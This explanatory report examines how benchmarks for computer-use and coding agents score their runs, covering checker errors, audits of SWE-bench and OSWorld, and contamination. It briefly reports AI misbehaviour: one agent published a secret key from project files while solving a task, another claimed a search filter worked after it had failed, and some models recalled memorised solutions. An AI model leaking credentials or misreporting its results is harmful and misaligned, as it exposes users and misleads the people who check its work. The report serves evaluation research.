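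Since the 2025 release, the maintainers have changed about another 10% of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet. OSWorld scores over several years are therefore only an approximate record of agents' progress, because the test itself was changing.

Agents have still improved greatly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results updated on August 7, 2026, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, working from the screen without extra coding tools, scored 86.0% in one run with a limit of 100 steps. The students in the 2024 study scored 72.36% on the original tasks, but they had never used the programs, and the tasks have changed since. These scores show that agents can handle most short jobs on a Linux desktop. The best agents now fail so few tasks, and so many tasks are doubtful, that the benchmark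 can no longer reliably distinguish between those agents.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 108 tasks that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes for those in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, roughly ten times the number in the original.

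In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk. It must read the university's travel policy, find receipts in an email inbox, check them against a bank account, take the employee number from an earlier claim, and fill in and submit a new claim with supporting documents. In some tasks the situation changes during the run, as when a manager's message raises a budget limit after the agent has read the old one. In others, information is missing and the agent should ask the user for it. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

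As in WebArena, testers run their own copies of the websites. There are 31, and many keep their data in a JSON record. The setup script writes this record at the start, and the checker reads it at the end, along with any files the agent uploaded, so the checker doesn't have to find anything on a page.

Tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each. For the expense claim, these would cover details such as the amounts, account codes and attachments. The checker tests all of them on the final state, so an agent can complete them in any order but gets no credit for correct work that it later undid. One agent submitted the expense claim after 493 steps and earned 0.76 of the available score. It had entered some daily allowances for the wrong location and left a few images out of the attachments.

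Code does most of the checking, but model judges decide some questions that are hard to code, such as whether an email suits its context. These questions account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score in any task. The judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead of giving a general grade, which makes its verdicts easier to test against human answers. Yuan and colleagues took three states from each of 20 tasks and compared four judges' verdicts with those of human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge they chose, agreed with the annotators on 98.5% of checkpoints, and the weakest of the four agreed on 93.0%. Judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

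### Looking for wrong verdicts in both directions

The audits of OSWorld 2.0 are meant to catch false passes and false fails. For every task, a coding agent first writes tests of the scoring code. Two people who did not create the task then complete it, and several strong agents attempt it, which often reveals solutions the task's author had not thought of.

To find false passes, the team inspects these runs and has coding agents write tests that try to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route between several places and the checker looks only at the places on the route, an agent can pass with a driving route. To find false fails, the team looks for acceptable results that lost points, often because of harmless differences in format. If the team can describe the range of acceptable results, it makes the check more tolerant or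 gives it to a model judge. Otherwise it makes the instruction more specific or drops the task.

These audits are more thorough than those for the first OSWorld, but they missed some errors. In a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new one and submitted the application. It still lost points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a fault in the checker. They also had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each run and had people verify the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs received a label for a possible mismatch between the task's true state and the state the scoring system recorded. The label also covers expired logins and missing files, so these figures aren't error rates, but they are a reason not to treat every lost point as the agent's mistake.

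Eight separate safety checks test for side effects, such as leaked passwords or damaged documents, on some of the tasks, but they do not affect the score. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on a programming task even though it published a secret key from the project's files.

XLANG Lab also handles corrections differently in OSWorld 2.0, publishing them in a new release and leaving the old one unchanged. Each release locks the versions of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machines. Developers should compare scores only within one release, a stricter rule than the first OSWorld had.

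### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 reports a success rate and a partial score. If an agent misses one checkpoint, the whole task counts as a failure in the success rate, but the partial score drops only by that checkpoint's weight.

The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. The partial score is higher because it includes credit for tasks the agent did not complete. On those tasks, it earned an average of about 43% of the credit, since (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43.

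The two scores can also rank agents differently. In this invented example, two agents attempt four tasks with ten equally weighted checkpoints each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Agent B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 25% | 85% |

Agent A completes twice as many tasks, but agent B meets many more checkpoints. Agent A is the better choice if nobody will check the work and an incomplete result is useless. Agent B may save more time if a person reviews everything and can easily find and fix what is missing.

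Something similar happened in the real results. When both could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The difference in partial score is too small to mean much, while the difference in success rate is about five or six tasks. The choice of score also affects public rankings. Epoch AI charts the success rate, whereas Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* ranks agents by partial score because it separates agents better when few of them complete any tasks.

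How much a partial result is worth depends on the task. In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants the agent to black out every spider in a gameplay video. One agent scored 0.69, but about eight and a half seconds into the video it had covered the wrong side of the frame and left a spider visible. For this user, the edited video may be no better than the original. But a draft expense claim with one wrong allowance could still save somebody an hour.

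The partial score depends on weights chosen by judgement, and an author can raise it by adding easy checkpoints. The success rate does not depend on the weights, but it is very sensitive to errors in the checker. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, the checker would fail about 13% of perfect runs (1 − 0.995²⁷), while their average partial score would drop by only half a point.

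The success rate also falls quickly as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the four models compared, including GPT-5.5, completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take more than about two and three-quarter hours. An agent can meet nearly every checkpoint in a long task and still fail because of one mistake, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean that the agent went wrong early.

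### Scores since the first release

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly in the months after its release. These are the newest ones listed by Steel.dev, with the best result from the paper for comparison:

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 20.6% | 54.8% |

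The rows come from somewhat different tests. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 on the August 8 release with modified tasks and grading, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of that release, with simulated delays. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but changes in the test are unlikely to explain the whole rise since June.

The 77.9% is a partial score and the 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified is a success rate, so comparing them does not show how much worse the best agents do on long tasks than on short ones. Claude Opus 4.8 has a success rate on both benchmarks. It completed 83.5% of the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

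By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.1 and Simular Sai both earned about 62% of the credit on the tasks they did not complete. Almost all of the difference between their partial scores comes from the number of tasks each one completed.

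## How unit tests grade software agents

OSWorld's checkers mostly inspect the files and settings that an agent leaves behind, while SWE-bench's checkers use unit tests on the code that the agent tried to repair. These tests run the code and compare its output with the expected result.

Suppose a spreadsheet library has a function, `average`, that averages the numbers in a column and skips blank cells. A test might call it on a column that holds 2, a blank and 4, and require the answer 3. If the function returns anything else or crashes, the test fails. Large projects have thousands of these tests, and developers run them after each change, mostly to check whether they have broken something that used to work.

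### From a repaired bug to a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an issue. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which contains the new code and usually some new tests. The project's maintainers discuss the pull request and merge it into the project if they are satisfied.

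Each task uses the project as it stood before one of these merges. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, and edits the code to solve the problem. Its edits make up a patch. It doesn't see the new tests, the discussion or the developer's own repair, which researchers call the gold patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that decide the verdict:

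- **FAIL_TO_PASS** tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's repair. They check whether the agent solved the reported problem.
- **PASS_TO_PASS** tests pass both before and after the developer's repair. They check whether the agent broke anything else.

The agent succeeds only if its patch passes every test in both sets. There is no partial score.

Unit tests don't check how a patch is worded, which is sensible because the same bug can have several good repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which had different code from the developer's version, and some changed a different part of the program. Comparing patches with the gold patch line by line would have the same weakness as action matching.

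The verdict also depends on a parser, a program that reads the test log to determine which tests passed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's parser often got this wrong. When one result in Django, a framework for building websites, took up two lines of the log, the parser recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. The repaired parser changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark, and 79 patches that had passed turned out to be failures.

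### One bug and three patches

Here is the `average` function from the invented spreadsheet library, written in Python:

```
def average(column):
    numbers = [x for x in column if x is not None]
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The second line collects the numbers and leaves out the blanks, which Python represents as `None`. The third divides the sum of the numbers by their count. If there are no numbers, the function tries to divide by zero and crashes. A user opens an issue: "average() crashes with a division error when a column has no numbers in it. Please raise a clear error instead."

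The developer who repairs the function makes it raise a `ValueError`, one of Python's standard error types, and adds a test that calls `average` on an empty column and requires that error. This is the FAIL_TO_PASS test. The older test with 2, a blank and 4 is the PASS_TO_PASS test. Three agents then attempt the task:

| Patch | What it does | Verdict | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raises a `ValueError` if there are no numbers left after removing the blanks | Pass | Yes |
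| B | Makes the same check but raises a new error type, `EmptyColumnError`, with a clear message | Fail | Yes |
| C | Raises a `ValueError` only if the column has no cells at all | Pass | No |

Patch B is a false fail. It does what the user asked, but the test accepts only a `ValueError`, which the issue never mentions. Patch C is a false pass because `average` still crashes on a column of blank cells, which also contains no numbers, and neither test includes such a column.

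The two errors need different fixes. A third test, on a column of blanks, would catch patch C but would not change the result for patch B. Fixing the error on patch B would mean either loosening the existing test to accept the patch or adding the required error type to the issue, in which case B would deserve to fail. It is debatable whether B's failure is unfair, since an agent that read the rest of the library might have noticed that the library's other functions all raise a `ValueError`.

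The PASS_TO_PASS test guards against a fourth kind of patch, which raises a `ValueError` whenever a column has no cells or contains a blank one. Such a patch would pass the new test but break the function for columns with blank cells.

### Tests written to confirm one change

The developer in this example did nothing wrong. A test in a pull request has to check that one particular repair works and fail if a later change undoes it. The developer can see the repair and use its names and messages in the test, because the test doesn't have to accept any other repair. It doesn't have to catch every mistake either, since the maintainers also read the code. But a benchmark uses the same test to grade patches from dozens of agents that have never seen the repair, and no maintainer reads those patches.

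OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives much the same explanation. Issues and pull requests are part of a long conversation between people, and the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

One SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, shows how a hidden test can require details that the issue doesn't mention. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting, and ended the issue by asking whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that `copy` "is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", and to say that support will end in version 0.24. The developers settled on this text while discussing the pull request, so an agent would have to guess both that they wanted a warning and its exact words.

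### How people screened SWE-bench in 2024

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove tasks like this one. They recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

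The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and picked 500 of the remaining 540 or so to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with the best available agent software, and it solved 33.2% of the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the dropped tasks had been impossible.

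This screening mostly addressed false fails. Reviewers had no rating for tests that were too weak and could only mention the problem in a comment box. They would probably have complained about Patch B's task. Patch C's problem, an untested column of blanks, is much easier to miss because a reviewer has to think of such a column to notice that it is untested.

### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

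The audit covered the 138 of the 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

The 82 flawed problems are 59.4% of those the engineers audited and 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 problems. Wu and colleagues point out that a sample chosen for its failures can show how tasks go wrong but not how common the faults are. Problems that o3 solved every time are unlikely to have impossible tests, but they could well have weak ones.

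OpenAI sorted most of the flaws into two types. One type, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, is the narrow test, which requires specific details of the developer's own solution. In one such problem, the user wants Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The developer's solution has a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If an agent gives its helper a different name, the test file can't load.

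In 18.8% of the problems, wide tests check for behavior not described in the issue. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the `nthroot_mod` function, but the task includes the text of only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

### Solutions the models had seen before

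The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include the bug report, the fix and the tests for a task, a problem researchers call contamination.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that `edit_only` had been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it implemented the parameter.

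To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could try different prompts over 15 turns, and another model judged how much each reply gave away. All three models knew some of the solutions:

- GPT-5.2 described the exact change in one Django repair, including the new condition, after seeing a fragment of the issue.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that another repair had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
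- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and reproduced details of its description and gold patch, down to the line numbers.

GPT-5 had access to the gold patches, so it could have leaked hints, although OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for this. The published examples show that the models had memorised some solutions, but not how many, or how often a model used one while working on a task.

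If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% (418 out of 500). In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, using Anthropic's own figures. A model with that score has solved 475 problems, including at least 57 of the flawed 82. Memory or good guessing could explain this, and the score alone can't show which. Guessing is plausible because `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation.

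Wu and colleagues treat contamination and weak tests as separate problems, because a new task can have poor tests and a well-tested task can be in the training data. In SWE-bench Verified, the two problems also make each other worse. A narrow test rewards memorization because it rejects fixes from good engineers who have never seen the original repair and accepts one from a model that remembers it.

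### SWE-Bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies training and test data. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The repairs are larger than those in Verified, and the tasks include written requirements and the names that the tests rely on, which ought to help with cases like patch B. OpenAI had also probed models for memorised solutions and found fewer signs of them than with Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch.

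The recommendation lasted five months. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark as well. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each of these tasks several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code to see whether a careful programmer could have worked out any detail that seemed to be missing. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis.

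The first review judged 200 tasks broken and the second 249. OpenAI's estimate for the benchmark is about 30%. This figure has a different denominator from the one in February:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
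| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the benchmark | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The audits' two headline figures, 59.4% and 30%, do not show that SWE-Bench Pro is the sounder benchmark. Each audit found faults only in the tasks it examined, and Pro has more known faults.

OpenAI names four kinds of fault. Two are the narrow and wide tests from the first audit, which it now calls overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. The third is a misleading prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The fourth is low coverage, where tests let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark,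 and the reviewing agents named it in 4.1%. This was the widest disagreement between the two reviews.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong by someone outside OpenAI, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That count leaves out low coverage, since a weak test doesn't make a task unsolvable. Without low coverage, OpenAI's two figures would be roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

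Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task when it withdrew its recommendation. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of what reviewers checked, which unstated details the tests require and what the builders did about leaks, plus a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the risk of memorised solutions. OpenAI put a warning about it beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7.

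### Adding tests to catch wrong patches

The audits mostly looked for right answers that the tests reject. Other researchers have looked for faulty patches like C by writing more tests and running them on patches that had already passed.

In *UTBoost*, GPT-4o reads the issue, the project and the original tests, then writes new tests. The software runs the new tests on the agent's patch and on the gold patch. If the outcomes differ, two of the researchers check whether the original tests had a gap. In a task from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, a function that fits a curve to *x* and *y* values had to handle missing data. The original test removed data from both *x* and *y*. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but stopped with an error when only *x* had missing data, which is presumably more common in practice.

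Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with gaps like this. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of 300 tasks, 170 of 599 patches failed (28.4%). With the repaired parser included, 169 patches in Verified and 176 in Lite had been wrongly accepted. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite, usually by a place or two. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's were rejected, both agents scored 53.6%.

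*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches much harder for gaps in the tests. GPT-5 first writes tests for lines of code that the repair affects and that no existing test reaches. A model then writes deliberately faulty patches that still pass, and other models vote on whether each one behaves differently from the gold patch. The method adds a new test to catch each patch confirmed as faulty. If a patch with only harmless differences fails a test, the model loosens that test.

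Of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second-place agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. All 30 agents changed places, but the order stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new lists (1 would mean no change).

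The *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. So the estimated share of bad patches was 1% or 20%, depending on who wrote the tests. The lower figure is certainly too low, because the tests covered very few tasks. The higher figure may be too high, because adding tests can only lower the scores of a fixed set of patches, whether or not the rejected patches are wrong.

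The main example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable. The issue asks Django's developers to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The gold patch also converts the password to text, and 25 agents' patches that didn't do so failed a new test in which the password was a number. Without the conversion, such a password would cause a real crash, but the issue, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention this case, and a maintainer might reasonably say that passwords should already be text.

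The researchers checked all 500 tasks for tests that were too strict. In 53 tasks, they found new tests that depended on details of the gold patch, and they corrected or removed those tests. Without those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches still fail and the average drop is 11.2 points. Two of the researchers studied 100 of the rejected patches and traced 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete repairs, much like patch C. Most of the effect therefore looks real, though its exact size depends on judgements about what an issue implies.

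Those judgements can be hard to make. Wu and colleagues describe a study called PatchDiff, which examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. Running all the tests the projects' developers had written, including those the benchmark leaves out, exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). Newly generated tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the gold patch. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

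Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the *SWE-ABS* method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-Bench Verified.

A published SWE-bench score therefore contains errors in both directions. Removing narrow tests would raise it, and adding missing tests would lower it. No study has made both corrections to the same set of results, so the net effect on scores is unknown.

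### Newer coding benchmarks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's second audit, because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. It replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the data company Datacurve. The change raised the index score of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

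DeepSWE also uses real projects, but its tasks don't come from old pull requests. Epoch AI describes it as having 113 tasks across 91 projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's staff wrote each task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. They also wrote each checker by hand to test what the program does, however the agent built it. This addresses the main weakness of pull-request tests, because whoever writes the checker knows from the start that it will have to judge many different solutions. It also costs more, which is probably one reason DeepSWE has far fewer tasks than the 2,294 in SWE-bench.

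*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives no SWE-bench score. Its coding results include DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (which tests jobs done by typing commands), FrontierCode and a private test of database work. Private tests are less likely to leak, but as Ganhotra objects, nobody outside the company can check them.

On DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%. One task is worth about 0.9 points, so these three are effectively tied. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, Claude Opus 5 52.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.1%.

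## How often automatic verdicts agree with human ones

The SWE-bench audits mostly looked for faults in tasks and tests. Researchers can also test a grader directly by having people judge which runs in a finished set succeeded, then comparing those labels with the grader's verdicts. This works for both checkers and model judges, so it can show which makes fewer mistakes on the same runs.

### Precision, recall and agreement

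Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested graders this way on 1,302 runs by four agents across five web benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve pictures; AssistantBench, which sends agents to real websites; and WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++, which cover office work in ServiceNow's software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and labelled each run a success or a failure. The human labels are not perfect either, as a second expert who relabelled one agent's WebArena runs agreed with the original labels on 89.3% of them.

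The published comparison covers 1,106 of the runs, including 310 on WebArena. For those 310, the percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Experts: done | Experts: not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: pass | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Checker: fail | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| Total | 119 | 191 | 310 |

The usual measures all come from such a table:

- **Precision** is the share of the checker's passes that really were successes: 64 ÷ 81 = 79.0%.
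- **Recall** is the share of real successes that the checker passed: 64 ÷ 119 = 53.8%.
- **Agreement** is the share of all runs on which the checker and the experts reached the same verdict: (64 + 174) ÷ 310 = 76.8%.

The false-fail rate is the share of real successes that the checker marked as failures, here 55 ÷ 119, or 46.2%. It always equals 100% minus the recall. The false-pass rate is the share of real failures that the checker marked as successes, here 17 ÷ 191, or 8.9%.

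A high agreement rate can be misleading when most runs fail. A program that marked every run as a failure would still match the experts on 61.6% of runs, the share that the experts marked as failures. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Given how many runs each of them passed, the checker and the experts would agree on about 55.5% of runs by chance. They agreed on 76.8%, so kappa is (76.8 − 55.5) ÷ (100 − 55.5), or about 0.48.

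### Strict checkers and lenient judges

Across all five benchmarks, the checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges, all of which had higher recall but lower precision than the checkers. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

By these figures, GPT-4o made 156 mistakes on the 1,106 runs and the checkers made 162, so they agreed with the experts at almost the same rate, about 86% and 85%. Most of the checkers' mistakes (130) were false fails, while most of GPT-4o's (106) were false passes.

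In a typical false fail, a WebArena task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the checker accepted only the bare name. A typical false pass comes from a VisualWebArena task to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right box but never bought it, and GPT-4o described the purchase as complete. Judges also tended to accept the agent's own account. In one WorkArena++ run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, which the judge accepted.

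The checkers differed greatly in quality. WorkArena's had a recall of 91.9% and never passed a failed run. Recall was 38.5% on WorkArena++ and 12.5% on AssistantBench, although the AssistantBench figure is based on only eight successes. Users therefore can't judge a particular benchmark's checker from a single number for rule-based grading.

### The audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined some of these runs in July 2026. Their paper, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 public runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 from the AgentRewardBench collection and 57 from OSWorld-Verified.

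GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all 150 runs independently. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, plus a sample of 30 on which they agreed. The human labels were final for these runs, and a majority vote settled disputes. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

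Each run was a real failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear. A broken task is one the agent could not complete because, for example, the instructions were impossible or a website was down.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
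| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Dong and colleagues count both false fails (10.7%) and broken tasks (4.7%) as wrong verdicts, but only the false fails are errors in the checker. One of the broken tasks, from OSWorld, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a bot-blocking test from another.

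The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. By the same method, the interval for WorkArena's 0 out of 24 runs up to about 14%, and the interval for WebArena's 5 out of 23 runs from about 10% to 42%. The experts in the 2025 study did find errors by WorkArena's checker, which had missed 3 of 37 successes.

The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that both human groups and both models reviewed, the human groups judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the verdicts wrong, and the models judged 13.5% and 7.7% wrong. These runs were harder than average because they included every run the models had disputed, but the spread suggests that the 15.3% figure could easily have been a few points higher or lower with different reviewers.

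The audit examined no passes, so it gives no information about false passes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs, including passes, by agents that call software tools. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). Disagreement was lowest on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark graded mainly by rules, where they found 8 false fails and 3 false passes. It was highest, at 30.5%, on LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge. These figures deserve less weight than the others because the paper has some obvious mistakes, such as using a flight cancellation as its main example from τ²-Bench's shopping tasks.

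### Two ways to count false fails

The audit judged 21.7% of WebArena's recorded failures to be false fails, while the 2025 labels give a false-fail rate of 46.2%. These percentages have different denominators. In the table of 310 runs, the checker wrongly failed 55, which is 46.2% of the 119 real successes and 24.0% of the 229 recorded failures. The audit's 21.7% is also a share of recorded failures, and it is close to the 24.0%. Because the runs came from the same collection, this is more a check on the labelling than a fresh sample.

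The share of recorded failures that are wrong also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 10% of real successes and never passes a real failure. If an agent truly completes 20 of 100 tasks, the checker fails 2 of those 20 and all 80 real failures, so about 2% of the recorded failures are wrong. If the agent truly completes 90, the checker fails 9 of those and all 10 real failures, so about 47% are wrong. As agents improve, reviewers who read only the failures will find that a growing share are checker errors, even if the checker has not changed.

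### Checkers tested on application state

The two studies of web tasks suggest that checkers are unreliable, but *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much more favourable result. OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Its checkers read each application's state from whichever source is most dependable, such as a saved file, a database or the program's scripting interface.

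People labelled finished runs of 120 tasks. The checkers agreed with their verdicts on 113 tasks (94.2%), and a model judge agreed on 95 (79.2%). The judge used the same list of criteria as the checkers. It read the agent's actions to find the important steps, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. On single criteria, it agreed with people 92.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the checkers. A task has about seven checks on average, so a small gap per criterion becomes a larger gap per task.

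The judge mostly had trouble with details that are barely visible in a screenshot. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. A program that reads the cells finds the mistake immediately.

Wei and colleagues improved the checkers after running an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and comparing each checker's verdict with that of a language model that had inspected the run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of those, and an automatic repair process fixed 68. On the 120 tasks that people had labelled, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with the human labels from 85.2% to 94.1%.

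The comparison favours checkers in one way, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. For example, code could not check whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connected two boxes. A judge with screenshots might well have done better than a checker on those tasks.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports even higher agreement on web tasks. It has three imitation websites, each in six designs from different periods of the web, and code checks 229 of its 231 goals. The checking functions resemble those of the original WebArena but are more robust. They ignore capitalization, accents and punctuation, treat "thirteen" as 13, and match whole words, so that "10" does not match "100".

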